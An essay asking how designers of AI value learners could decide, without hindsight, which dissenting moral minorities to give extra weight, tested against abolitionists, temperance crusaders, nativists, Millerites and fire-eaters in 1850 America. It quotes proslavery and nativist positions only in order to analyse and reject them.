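# Choosing which dissenting moral minorities to give extra weight without the benefit of hindsight

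## The problem of picking the right dissenters in advance

A moral minority is a group whose members believe, unlike most of their society, that an accepted practice is wrong or that everyone has some neglected duty. The abolitionists, who campaigned against slavery in the United States before the Civil War, are the standard example of a minority that was right. Historians and philosophers have long asked whether anyone could have recognised this at the time. The question now matters in practice to people who design artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems learn what is right or wanted from the judgments of large numbers of people, and a system that followed the majority in 1850 would have adopted its view of slavery.

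In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observed that it can be hard "in real time" to tell movements that later generations will treat as moral common sense, such as abolition, from those they will find quaint or misguided, such as Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. His other examples of the misguided kind are the book burners of Boston's Watch and Ward Society and the societies for the suppression of vice, which campaigned against claret, contraceptives and sexually candid novels. He thinks the past still offers some clues, and proposes three signs that a practice is headed for condemnation.

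In 1850, abolitionists were one of several confident minorities in the United States. Others included temperance crusaders, nativists who campaigned against the political influence of Catholic immigrants, Adventists who had expected the end of the world, and Southern "fire-eaters" who urged secession to protect slavery. A test for choosing which dissenters to give extra weight is useful only if a neutral observer using it then would have chosen the abolitionists but not the other four groups.

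### What a value learner does with a minority

A value learner is an AI system that infers what is right or wanted from human judgments, choices or texts. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives the usual reason for building one. Human values are too complicated to write down, and a list that leaves out a single dimension may lead to very bad outcomes. Soares proposed training systems to learn values instead, as engineers already do for recognising cats in videos. Hardly anyone could write a formal rule for that by hand, but a program can learn it from labelled examples.

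*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as arguably the most common alignment method today. People are shown pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

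*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that standard practice averages everyone's preferences into one reward model, which erases the ones that conflict. Suppose that 100 people compare two answers about a disputed practice, and 97 prefer the answer that excuses it while 3 prefer the one that condemns it. The reward model learns that the excusing answer is better. A system that always picks the best-scoring answer will then excuse the practice every time, and the three objectors will have no effect on what it says. Real training leaves a little randomness in the model's answers, but *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calculates that with a typical setting, an 80 to 20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001 in those answers.

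Pairwise comparisons also leave out any reasons a minority might give for being heard. A mark beside answer A does not show why the rater preferred it, how strongly, or whether the choice expresses a private taste or a view of the public good, so an abolitionist's mark looks the same as that of someone who misread the question.

One reasonable argument for averaging is that some disagreement is noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons across three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same scenario roughly 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Pooling many answers cancels out this kind of inconsistency, but it also cancels out considered dissent. *Large Language Models Should Learn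 Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that much disagreement among raters reflects real differences of view.

Upweighting means counting one group's judgments for more than its share of the people consulted. It goes further than proportional representation, which Slocum and colleagues make possible with a modified training method. Under strict proportionality, a view that 3 people in 100 hold would appear in about 3 answers in 100, and nobody would need to judge whether those 3 people are right. Upweighting requires that judgment, because extra weight for one group reduces everybody else's share and somebody has to decide who deserves it. In 1850, a proportional system would have given abolitionist answers occasionally, while an upweighted one might have strongly favored abolition or secession, depending on which minority its designers chose.

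The choice matters more if value learners influence the people they learn from. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that models trained on human feedback adopt their raters' moral blind spots and may entrench them across a whole society. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a population in which each person has an AI assistant that pulls them back towards a stored picture of their earlier values. A strong, constant pull kept the simulated people from adapting when conditions changed. In 1850, such assistants might have made the abolitionists' job harder by faithfully holding everyone else to their earlier values.

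### Rules for a fair test

Below, a criterion means a test for choosing which dissenters to give extra weight, and it may not name any cause. "Give extra weight to people who oppose slavery" picks out the abolitionists, but it is useless because anyone who could write it already knows which dissenters were right.

Anyone applying a criterion may use only what people could have known by the cut-off, 31 December 1850. It is easy enough to exclude later events such as the Civil War, the Thirteenth Amendment and the repeal of Prohibition, but hindsight can also influence which thinkers people cite as examples. In *Future-proof ethics* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham called for the abolition of slavery and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts well before most people did. Karnofsky counts this, with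 reservations, in favour of utilitarian ethics. But Bentham is a famous utilitarian partly because those views won. James Fitzjames Stephen, also a utilitarian, wrote a book against John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty and of women's rights, and hardly anyone cites his record as evidence about utilitarianism.

Researchers who use language models to study the past face the same problem. A modern model that appears to predict a historical event may only be recalling it, according to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to pretend it lives in an earlier period does not reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Human readers cannot erase what they know, so the best substitute is probably a strict rule about what evidence they may use.

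Every criterion must also apply to all five groups with the same standard of proof, so evidence that counts in favor of an abolitionist also counts in favor of a secessionist who can produce it.

A criterion can miss a group that is right, as majority opinion missed the abolitionists, or promote a group whose cause people now judge mistaken (a false positive). It is easy to avoid one error by ignoring the other. If a designer gives extra weight to every confident minority, the abolitionists will be included, but so will the fire-eaters, who defended slavery and urged secession. Giving extra weight to no one prevents false positives but does nothing to help the abolitionists end slavery.

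The harm done by overlooking the right dissenters or promoting the wrong ones depends on the case. The 1850 census counted about 3.2 million enslaved people, so overlooking the abolitionists was a serious error. Promoting the fire-eaters would have strengthened slavery. Because the two groups wanted opposite things, a criterion that both meet adds weight to both sides of the same question, which could intensify the dispute without producing a better answer.

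### A telephone to Archimedes

A criterion may formally satisfy all these rules and still presuppose its answer. In *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes a relevant thought experiment in which a modern speaker can advise Archimedes of Syracuse by telephone. The telephone transmits methods of thinking rather than conclusions, so Archimedes hears what the speaker's procedure for arriving at the advice would have produced in his own time.

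If a speaker recommends votes for women by recalling what modern culture regards as good government, the equivalent in Syracuse is to recall what Syracusans regarded as good government. Archimedes therefore hears that he should install a virtuous tyrant like Hiero II, who gave the city fifty years of peace. Careful argument does not help. A speaker who reasons step by step from neutral premises to equality before the law has followed the procedure "find an argument that will bring a neutral listener to my era's view", so Archimedes hears an equally careful argument that wealthy male landowners deserve special privileges.

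Yudkowsky writes, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there," and uses slavery as an example. Anyone today can produce arguments against slavery on request. But he argues that the first people to turn against it cannot have done so by searching for such arguments, because a person who looks for them has already turned against slavery.

A designer who knows that the abolitionists were right, and turns what set them apart into a criterion, is in effect describing the people their own society honours. A respectable Bostonian who did the same in late 1850 might well have described the statesmen behind that year's Compromise between North and South, and the resulting criterion would have favoured moderation and respect for the law. Soares retells a machine-learning parable in which engineers trained a classifier to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well, even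 on pictures they had held back from training, but failed on new ones. The photographers had shot the tanks on a cloudy day and the empty woods on a sunny one, so the classifier had learned to detect brightness. A criterion fitted to one famous success could likewise reflect incidental features of that case.

The telephone can transmit a method that the speaker follows without knowing where it leads. Yudkowsky's example is doubt. If someone who has seriously wondered whether the scientific method is flawed talks about that, Archimedes will hear serious doubts about deference to authority. If the speaker only pretends to doubt, Archimedes will hear Socratic questioning that ends up favouring deference. Sensible modern advice does no better. When a reader proposed urging Archimedes to make useful devices that earn money, Yudkowsky concluded that the message might arrive as praise for conquering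 enemy territory, because educated people now take the benefits of invention for granted. A summary that the LessWrong contributor badger (2011) posted with a rerun of Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Chronophone Motivations*, describes the aim as finding policies that are good "when you don't know your destination in advance".

One way to test a criterion is to ask whether someone in 1850 with no view on slavery, or with the wrong one, could have had a reason to adopt it before seeing whom it favoured. "Give more weight to witnesses whose checkable claims have held up" seems like a candidate. A slaveholder could have accepted it in a dispute over cotton prices. It could also have counted against the abolitionists, which suggests that it wasn't designed to favour them.

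Designers should not rely too heavily on the chronophone thought experiment. One reader objected that a modern rationalisation has no unique ancient equivalent, so nobody can say what the chronophone would transmit. That seems right, and it means the thought experiment can give reason to doubt a criterion but cannot show that one is sound. It is also stricter than a designer needs to be, since someone might find a sound test by studying the abolitionists. The test's suspicious origin is a reason to try it on groups that played no part in its design. The other four minorities serve that purpose to a degree, but four is a small number, and a modern designer knows how all of them turned out.

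### Moral progress or the passage of time

To test whether a criterion missed groups that were right or promoted groups that were wrong, somebody has to decide which groups were right. They can use hindsight to decide this, even though the criterion itself must not rely on it. Similarly, physicians can check a bedside diagnosis against an autopsy, even though the autopsy comes too late to help the patient.

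Later opinion is the most convenient standard for judging which dissenters were right. Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark on it, training language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of each period. One of the benchmark's challenges scores an AI system by how close its values come to those of later centuries, with more credit for centuries further ahead. This scoring assumes that later values are better, although the researchers describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral progress.

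Many people reject that assumption. Karnofsky's essay recommended trying to make decisions that will look better after a great deal of moral progress. Readers replied that future people will condemn the present just as people today condemn the past, and that this need not be progress. In a follow-up, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky describes their objection that calling the acceptance of homosexuality progress is circular, because it judges the past by today's standards and finds today better. Some of the objectors believe in objective moral truth and see no reason to consult future opinion. Others think morality is wholly subjective and are content with the standards of their own time.

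A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time* used a graph to illustrate how people looking back on random changes in values would see a long approach to their own views. In this model, a society's values are a point that moves at random through a space of many dimensions. If the steps are independent and equally large on average, the point's expected squared distance from where it finally stops is proportional to the number of steps left, so it shrinks steadily to zero.

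Karnofsky answers that "progress" means the changes that the reader endorses, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, not simply whatever happens later. He does not claim that today's society is better overall. He asks what he would think after the kind of reflection and learning that he expects to improve his judgment, rather than planning to defer to his future self as such. If a reader sees the acceptance of homosexuality as nothing but random change, Karnofsky accepts that they disagree deeply and does not argue further.

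The commenter largely accepted this but kept one worry, the most important one for choosing a criterion. An unreliable process can produce a good change, so endorsing the change doesn't show that the process was reliable. If moral ideas spread because they sound good, that may have helped gay people but may do damage on the next question. Others in the discussion added that people in the past may have been right about things that people now get wrong. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer considers the case for moral decline weak and defends moral progress without relying on objective moral facts.

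The problem also arises within a single person. When someone's answers about kidney patients shift within two weeks, Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier view, the later one, or neither. They think it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or was just tired, and one cannot tell which from the choices alone.

For the 1850 comparison, Karnofsky's reply seems good enough. The judgment that slavery was wrong rests on what slavery did to people, and would stand if the Confederacy had won the war. That judgment, rather than the later popularity of abolition, can serve as the standard for testing criteria. The right verdict is less clear for some of the other groups. Few readers will want to defend the fire-eaters, but a reader may well think that the temperance crusaders were right about the harm that drink did and wrong to want it banned. For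 that reader, a criterion that favors the temperance crusaders is only half wrong.

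## The confident minorities of 1850

Each of the five minorities had attached several claims to its main one, and its members disagreed about which claims mattered. Anyone who read the newspapers and the societies' annual reports in 1850 could have found out fairly easily what each group wanted, but much less easily how many people belonged. Membership counts came from the groups themselves, some of which were secret, and the best figures mostly describe the 1830s or early 1840s.

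### Abolitionists

Abolitionists held that slavery was a sin and that slaveholders, like other sinners, had to stop at once. Loveland and Das (2023), in *American Anti-Slavery Society*, trace immediatism to this idea. Immediatism was the demand that emancipation begin at once, without compensating owners or deporting the freed. Revival preachers called for immediate repentance, and abolitionists expected slaveholders who repented to free their slaves. The sixty delegates who founded the American Anti-Slavery Society in Philadelphia in 1833 also pledged to win equal rights for black Americans.

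Earlier opponents of slavery had asked for less. Holcomb's *The Abolitionist Movement* describes the eighteenth-century societies in Pennsylvania and New York, which worked through the law for gradual emancipation and an end to the slave trade. The American Colonization Society, which dates from 1817, proposed to send free black people and freed slaves to Africa. William Lloyd Garrison, the Boston editor who became the most famous abolitionist, supported colonization before he turned against it. Many black activists had already rejected it, and the pamphleteer David Walker called it a white supremacist hoax. So a person in 1850 could oppose slavery and still reject both immediatism and racial equality.

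The immediatists had split in 1840. Garrison kept control of the American Anti-Slavery Society, which supported women's rights and relied on persuasion. The New York merchants Lewis and Arthur Tappan left with about three hundred others and set up a rival society that would not tie abolition to other causes. Many of those who left turned to electoral politics. Their Liberty Party asked Congress to abolish slavery in the District of Columbia, end the slave trade between states and admit no new slave states.

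By 1838 the undivided society claimed 250,000 members in 1,350 local chapters, or between 1 and 2 percent of Americans. After the split nobody could count the whole movement, and votes are a poor substitute. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement*, the Liberty Party won fewer than 7,100 votes for president in 1840 and about 62,000 in 1844. Those totals leave out women, most black men, and the followers of Garrison who refused on principle to vote. In 1848 the party merged with antislavery Democrats and Whigs to form the Free Soil Party, which won about 300,000 votes, a tenth of the total. But Free Soilers wanted only to end slavery in the capital and keep it out of the western territories, and they dropped the demand for equal rights. Treating their share of the vote as the abolitionist share would overstate support for abolition several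 times over.

### Temperance crusaders

Temperance crusaders believed that drink endangered the soul and caused poverty, crime, insanity and cruelty at home. Their programme had grown steadily stricter. Hampel's *Temperance and Temperance Movement* begins with a Massachusetts society of 1813 whose members drank moderately and hoped others would copy them. The American Temperance Society, which ministers led from 1826, asked people to pledge to give up distilled spirits and, from the mid-1830s, also wine and beer. Few liquor sellers closed voluntarily, so some societies began pressing local officials to refuse all licences. By the early 1850s, many crusaders wanted statewide prohibition.

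Temperance reformers disagreed over whether to rely on persuasion or the law. In the early 1840s the Washingtonians, a society that set out to reform drunkards through sympathy, rejected laws against drinkers and sellers. Glinski (2021), in *Love Purity and Fidelity*, quotes a supporter who said they had replaced "the love of law with the law of love". The society had 80,000 members in Massachusetts alone by 1842, but it declined quickly later in the decade, partly because legal action had become more acceptable. By 1850 the advocates of a ban included Neal Dow, a businessman in Portland, Maine, while the Irish priest Theobald Mathew was touring the country to administer the pledge in person.

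Hampel puts membership at about 1.5 million in 1835, nearly one in five free white adults, and about half of the members were women. The University of Texas at Austin's *Moral Reform* gives an estimate of two million people pledged by that year. Some of the gap may reflect the difference between signing a pledge and joining a society, and neither number shows how many people kept their promise. Nearer the cut-off, the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Sons of Temperance* puts that order's peak membership at 238,903 in 1851. The order admitted only men and had branches in Canada and Britain.

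Temperance supporters were a different sort of minority from abolitionists. Abstainers were numerous and respectable, even in parts of the South. Supporters of a legal ban were a smaller group within the movement, and their number in 1850 is unknown. Their victories came after the cut-off, with Maine's prohibition law of 1851, similar laws in about a dozen other states by 1855, and the national ban of 1920.

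### Nativists

Nativists claimed that Catholic immigrants owed their first loyalty to the Pope, and that politicians were trading offices and school policy for their votes. In New York City, the quarrel over schools did much to organise the nativists. In 1840 Governor William Seward recommended schools in which immigrants' children could learn from teachers who shared their language and faith. The city's Catholics, about 70,000 people, then asked for a share of the public school money, which a largely Protestant organisation controlled.

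Scisco (1901), in *Political Nativism*, reprints the principles that the city's American Republican Party announced in 1843. The party wanted to make immigrants live in the country for twenty-one years before they could vote, repeal the new school law, and keep foreigners out of office. But immigrants who could already vote would keep that right, and later arrivals could own land and enjoy every other right of citizenship.

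Early election results understate the nativists' support because, as Scisco notes, many of them preferred to vote for sympathetic Whigs. Samuel Morse, better known for the telegraph, ran for mayor of New York in 1841 and received 77 votes, after someone sent the newspapers a forged letter announcing his withdrawal. That November an anti-Catholic ticket won about 470 of the more than 34,000 votes in the city, and an antislavery ticket won about 120. In 1844 the nativists' own candidate, the publisher James Harper, became mayor.

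By 1850 much of the nativist movement had gone into secret or half-secret societies. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Nativist Riots and the Know Nothing Party* reports that the Order of United Americans, which Harper and Thomas Whitney founded, claimed 2,000 members in 1846 and 30,000 in 1851. The Order of the Star-Spangled Banner had only just begun. It grew into the Know-Nothing party, which swept several state elections from 1854. Smarthistory's *The rise of nativism in the United States* cites an estimate of about a million members of nativist societies in the 1850s, nearly all of whom joined after the cut-off. A neutral observer in 1850 would probably have judged nativism a local nuisance that had had a few successful years.

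### Millerites and their successors

William Miller, a farmer from the border of New York and Vermont, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844. His moral claim was that humanity was growing steadily worse and that only Christ could put the world right, by destroying the wicked and gathering the righteous. Millerites therefore had almost no political programme. They spread the news and urged people to repent, and their chief organiser, the Boston minister Joshua Himes, distributed about four million pieces of literature in four years.

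Baker (2023), in *The Year of Jubilee is Come*, reports Miller's estimate of about 50,000 followers in the spring of 1844. The historian Whitney Cross guessed that a million more people were "skeptically expectant". The Adventist history *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4* mentions a figure of 150,000 to 200,000. Baker thinks a true count is impossible, because Millerites belonged to many churches and a person could believe in the date without telling anyone.

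All these figures describe the movement's peak. By 1850 Miller was dead, the public associated his name with religious madness, and Himes and other leaders held together a much smaller following. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, now the best known successor, did not formally organise until 1863.

### Fire-eaters

The fire-eaters claimed that slavery was right and benefited black and white people alike. Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina had called it "a positive good" in 1837, and many white Southerners who were not fire-eaters agreed. The fire-eaters also claimed that Southern states had a constitutional right to leave the Union and should use it before a hostile Northern majority could act against slavery. The best-known fire-eaters were Robert Barnwell Rhett of South Carolina, William Lowndes Yancey of Alabama and the Virginia planter and agricultural writer Edmund Ruffin. They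 differed over tactics, especially over whether one state should secede alone or wait for others.

An observer had to judge the fire-eaters' strength from conventions and elections, because they had no society with a membership roll. Delegates from nine slave states met at Nashville in June 1850 and declined to recommend secession. A smaller second session in November affirmed the right to secede. But Georgia's voters chose a large Unionist majority for a state convention that month, and in December the convention accepted the Compromise. Outright secessionists were thus a minority even among white Southerners, except perhaps in South Carolina. Eleven states seceded in 1860 and 1861, but in December 1850 secession looked less likely than it had in the spring.

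### People who belonged to several movements

Many reformers moved between these groups or belonged to more than one. Garrison edited a temperance newspaper before he founded his antislavery one. Himes, Miller's publicist, was also an abolitionist, a pacifist and a temperance advocate. The Adventist Peace Fellowship's *Joshua V. Himes* quotes Cross, who called Himes's Boston congregation "the virtual center in New England of every variety of enthusiastic reform". Himes also helped win over Joseph Bates, a later founder of Seventh-day Adventism. Adventist Review describes Bates as an advocate of colonization who came to accept immediate abolition.

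Some of the most striking cases come from Baker's research on black Millerites. John W. Lewis was an agent for several antislavery societies, founded the first black temperance society in New England, and became a Millerite preacher in 1842. William Watkins, a Baltimore teacher, helped persuade Garrison to give up colonization for immediate abolition. He later accepted Miller's prediction and joined the Millerites, and in 1850 he was still leading an Adventist congregation.

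Someone's view of slavery was also no guide to their view of Catholics. Elijah Lovejoy, the Illinois editor whom a mob killed in 1837, attacked both slavery and the Catholic Church in his newspaper. The minister Lyman Beecher, a leading temperance preacher, warned that Catholics were plotting to control the West, but he favoured colonization over immediate abolition. Seward, the nativists' great enemy over the New York schools, was by 1850 one of the Senate's strongest opponents of the spread of slavery.

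People who belonged to both the abolitionist and temperance movements are hard to count, but membership figures set rough limits on the overlap. If abolitionists had joined temperance societies at the general rate of one in five, about 50,000 of the 250,000 abolitionists would have belonged to both. The true number was probably much higher, since both movements grew out of the same religious revivals. But even if every abolitionist had joined, five out of six temperance members would not have been abolitionists.

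Masters and Young (2022), in *The Power of Religious Activism in Tocqueville’s America*, offer statistical support for the common origin of the temperance and antislavery movements. They counted temperance societies in 55 New York counties between 1828 and 1834, and antislavery societies between 1835 and 1838. Evangelical activity in a county was correlated with the founding and growth of both kinds of society. This correlation does not prove that the same people joined both, because a revival could have led one neighbour to join a temperance society and another to join an antislavery society.

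Shared members did not always help both causes. American Heritage's *When Hereafter Was Now* quotes Garrison's complaint that many former reformers had lost interest in everything except the burning of the world. Lewis, for example, wrote to black Christians in April 1844 that abolitionism had failed them and that they should stop trusting in laws, legislatures and votes, because only Christ's return would end slavery. Samuel Ringgold Ward, a black abolitionist editor, also expected Christ to return soon, but he argued in January 1850 that believers still had a duty to vote against slavery.

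### Weighting a person, a movement or a claim

Because of this overlap, a designer has to decide what to attach the extra weight to. Suppose a value learner consults 100 Americans in 1850. Three are abolitionists who also want liquor banned, and twelve other people want it banned too. The designer triples the weight of the three abolitionists because their case against slavery passed some test. Weighted support for abolition rises from 3% to about 8.5%, as intended. Support for banning liquor also rises, from 15% to nearly 20%, although nobody has tested the case for a ban.

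Giving a person extra weight therefore also gives weight to everything else they believe. Lewis hated slavery just as much in the spring of 1844 as he did in 1841, but extra weight in 1841 would have strengthened organised abolitionism, while in 1844 it would have strengthened the view that such work was pointless.

To give a whole movement extra weight, someone has to decide which views represent it. After 1840 the abolitionists had two rival national societies and a political party. A designer who went by the largest vote would have chosen the Free Soil platform, which left slavery alone in the states where it existed. Lewis would also have received extra weight three times, as an abolitionist, a temperance supporter and a Millerite.

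Garrison judged people and their claims separately. Morgan (2007), in *Peacemaking Heritage Series*, reprints Garrison's February 1843 editorials on the Millerite leaders. Garrison wrote, "I respect the motives and admire the zeal of Mr. Miller," and counted him as a friend of temperance and antislavery. But he considered Miller's view of the Second Coming "pernicious and untenable". He called Himes a sincere and worthy man who had fallen for an absurd theory. A designer who followed Garrison's example could give weight to Himes's argument against slavery without giving any to his belief about 1843.

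The claim therefore seems the safest unit for most purposes, but it has to include the reasons behind it, because a claim alone can mislead. Garrison's society had been urging the free states to leave the Union since 1844 so that they would no longer take part in slavery. Rhett wanted the slave states to leave in order to protect it. A system that gave extra weight to "the Union should be dissolved" would have pooled the votes of people who agreed on almost nothing else.

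Another risk is dividing a movement until only an attractive part is left. In 1839 a nativist association petitioned the New York senate for a voter registry to prevent election fraud. Voter registration is now ordinary practice, but that does not mean the nativists were right. A reasonable safeguard is to divide each movement only where its own members or close allies were already dividing it by the cut-off. In 1850 temperance advocates disagreed about whether to rely on persuasion or law, opponents of slavery about whether emancipation should be immediate or gradual, and secessionists about whether a state should act alone. An observer could have seen those divisions without knowing how the disputes would end.

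A person's record is still some evidence. Someone who has been a careful and honest witness on one subject deserves a better hearing on the next, though not automatic belief. Millerites were badly wrong about the date of Christ's return, but one abolitionist visitor told Garrison in 1843 that black people were treated better at Millerite meetings than at any antislavery convention he had attended. Loveland and Das note that white abolitionist leaders often confined black colleagues to minor roles or kept them out of local societies. At least some Millerites may have practiced racial equality better than the abolitionists, who were right about slavery.

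### How people judge these causes now

The table lists the main claims as their supporters made them by 1850, with the usual judgment of each today. Those judgments serve as the correct answers for testing the criteria.

| Minority | Claim | Judgment today |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Slavery is wrong and must end | Right |
| Abolitionists | Emancipation should begin at once, without paying owners | Widely accepted as a moral demand; disputed as a policy |
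| Abolitionists | Black Americans are entitled to equal rights | Right |
| Temperance crusaders | Heavy drinking does serious harm to drinkers and their families | Right |
| Temperance crusaders | Everyone should give up alcohol | Disputed |
| Temperance crusaders | The law should ban the sale of alcohol | Mostly judged wrong, with a serious minority view |
| Nativists | Catholic immigrants cannot be loyal citizens of a republic | Wrong |
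| Nativists | Immigrants should wait twenty-one years to vote | Mostly judged wrong |
| Millerites | Christ will return in 1843 or 1844 | False |
| Millerites | Human effort cannot end slavery | False |
| Fire-eaters | Slavery is good for everyone concerned | Wrong |
| Fire-eaters | States may secede to protect slavery | Wrong |

The dispute over immediatism is about how slavery should have been ended. Britain paid slave owners when it abolished slavery in its colonies, and some people think doing the same in the United States would have been better than a war that killed more than 600,000 people. Others reply that Southern owners showed little interest in selling, and that any compensation belonged to the people who had worked unpaid. Neither side defends slavery, so the disagreement does not affect the main verdict on the abolitionists.

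Nativism has a worse reputation than some of its demands. Bunk's *How the 19th-Century Know Nothing Party Shaped American Politics* associates the Know-Nothings with xenophobia and conspiracy theories, as many people do. Countries still require immigrants to wait before they become citizens, and voters still disagree about how many to admit. But people now reject the claim that a person's religion or birthplace makes them unfit to take part in government.

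Christ did not return in 1844 as the Millerites had predicted, and emancipation later refuted the belief that only he could end slavery. Baker accepts that Lewis was mistaken on this point, but asks readers not to dismiss the movement as crazy. He argues that believing in imminent deliverance was an understandable response to churches and governments that had failed black Americans. The failed prediction also did not settle the wider Christian hope for a Second Coming, which is a matter of faith. The fire-eaters have no comparable defence. Philosophers disagree about whether a region may ever secede without consent, but hardly any would accept protecting slavery as a good reason.

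Temperance is the hardest case. The crusaders' factual claim has held up well, and in some respects medical opinion has moved further in their direction. The World Health Organization stated in 2023 that no level of drinking is safe. Opponents of a ban usually object that adults may take risks with their own bodies and that Prohibition made criminals rich. Defenders answer that much of the harm fell on other people. A wife in 1850 often had little legal claim to the wages her husband spent on drink, and she could seldom leave him. Defenders also point out that Americans drank less in the early years of Prohibition. Most countries have settled on taxes, licences and age limits, although some American counties still forbid the sale of alcohol.

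A criterion that selects the temperance crusaders therefore produces a false positive only if the extra weight goes to banning alcohol, and a reader who supports prohibition would not consider even that a false positive.

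## The quality and consistency of the arguments

An observer in 1850 choosing between these groups could have started by reading what they published and judging who argued best. Slaveholders might have agreed to a rule that gives extra weight to the best arguments before they knew whom it favoured, because Southern lawyers and ministers also prided themselves on argument. The rule also uses people's reasons, which pairwise comparisons leave out.

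### How to grade a moral argument

To make this a criterion, graders need a fixed procedure. For each group, they take a text that members treated as a leading statement of their case before the cut-off, such as a founding declaration or a much reprinted book. (If graders could pick any text they liked, they might find a brilliant one for the group they favoured and a crude one for its rivals.) They then ask four questions:

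- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
- Do opponents already accept the premises?
- Does the writer answer the objections that people were actually making?
- Does the conclusion fit the moral judgments that both sides treat as settled?

Philosophers call the kind of thinking behind the last question consistency reasoning. It means revising a moral judgment because it conflicts with your judgment of a case you accept as relevantly similar. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, give the example of someone who thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs but eats pork from factory farms. Pigs seem as intelligent as dogs and as able to feel pain, so that person has to find some other difference that matters or change one of the two judgments.

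Kumar and May think that general principles are easier to abuse than comparisons between two concrete cases. People can read a principle strictly when they dislike something and loosely when they want to do it, and if two principles conflict, they can appeal to whichever one suits them. Alexander McLeod, a New York minister, compared concrete cases in a sermon against slavery. He argued that if a man who steals a purse, a coat or a horse does wrong, then a man who steals somebody's father or brother cannot be innocent.

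### From the Declaration of Independence to emancipation

The document collection Teaching American History reprints the Declaration of Sentiments that the founders of the American Anti-Slavery Society adopted in December 1833. They opened with the Declaration of Independence and its claim that all men are created equal. Angelina Grimké, a Southern abolitionist, argued from the same words in her 1836 appeal to the Christian women of the South. Put together and written out line by line, their argument runs roughly as follows:

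1. All men are created equal and have an inalienable right to liberty.
2. The people whom Americans hold as slaves are men in this sense.
3. So they have an inalienable right to liberty.
4. Nobody can lose an inalienable right through sale, inheritance or the passage of time.
5. So no owner has a rightful claim to them, however good the title deed.
6. Anyone who is keeping what belongs to someone else must return it at once, and cannot ask for payment.
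7. So slaveholders must free their slaves at once and without compensation.

The argument is valid, and at least one opponent conceded the step that mattered most to immediatists. George Addison Baxter, in *An Essay on the Abolition of Slavery*, wrote that if slavery always involves guilt on the master's part, "the argument is brought to an end at once". He therefore had to deny that slavery always involves such guilt. A proslavery reader could deny this in several ways, each with a drawback.

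Calhoun rejected the premise about equality. In June 1848 he told the Senate that it was false to say men are born free and equal, and that the country was beginning to suffer for putting this error in its Declaration. His position is consistent, but it gives up the reason Americans had offered the world for their independence. It also makes it harder to explain to white Southerners without slaves, who were most of the South's white population, why they should count as any planter's equal.

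Other readers accepted the Declaration but took "all men" to mean white men. This conflicted with Southern laws, which treated slaves as people by trying them for crimes and making it an offence to teach them to read. Others made the milder claim that black people were human but as unfit for freedom as children. That comparison does not justify slavery, because guardians may not sell their wards and children eventually grow up. The claim about ability was also factual, and anyone could check it against the newspaper that Frederick Douglass was editing in Rochester after escaping from slavery.

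A reader could also accept everything except the demand to act at once, as many eighteenth-century opponents of slavery did, including the French philosopher Condorcet. According to Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Condorcet accepted that slavery violated universal rights but wanted emancipation to take decades, because he imagined that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, on the ground that their rights were being violated, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson points out in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018).

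*The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* describes how antislavery writers often answered claims of natural inferiority by saying that slavery itself damaged people's minds and morals. Some of their contemporaries then used the same point to argue against freeing anyone soon. Consistency reasoning therefore favours the immediatists over the gradualists. This would have surprised most respectable opponents of slavery in 1850, who regarded the immediatists as the unreasonable ones.

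The society's founders also argued from settled law. Congress had banned the import of slaves from 1808, and in 1820 it made the trade piracy, punishable by death. The founders saw no difference in principle between the African trade and American slavery. Grimké thought it was sophistry to say that fetching slaves from Africa was sinful but keeping those who "come down by inheritance" was innocent. A slaveholder could answer that the trade involved kidnapping and mass death at sea, while inheriting a plantation did not. That is a real difference, but it does not explain how an heir could have a better title to a slave than the kidnapper had.

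### How the five groups score

A strict grader would still have found faults in the Declaration of Sentiments. Its signers gave five reasons against compensating owners, including that any payment should go to the slaves. But they asserted without argument that black Americans were the equals of white ones, the premise their opponents were most likely to deny. They quoted the verse in Exodus against stealing men but didn't address the one in Leviticus that lets Israelites buy slaves from neighbouring nations, which proslavery ministers often cited. They also asked slaves to reject violence, which they called an evil that no good result can excuse. That principle would condemn the American Revolution too, but they praised the revolutionaries of 1776 for fighting over grievances that were "trifling" beside slavery.

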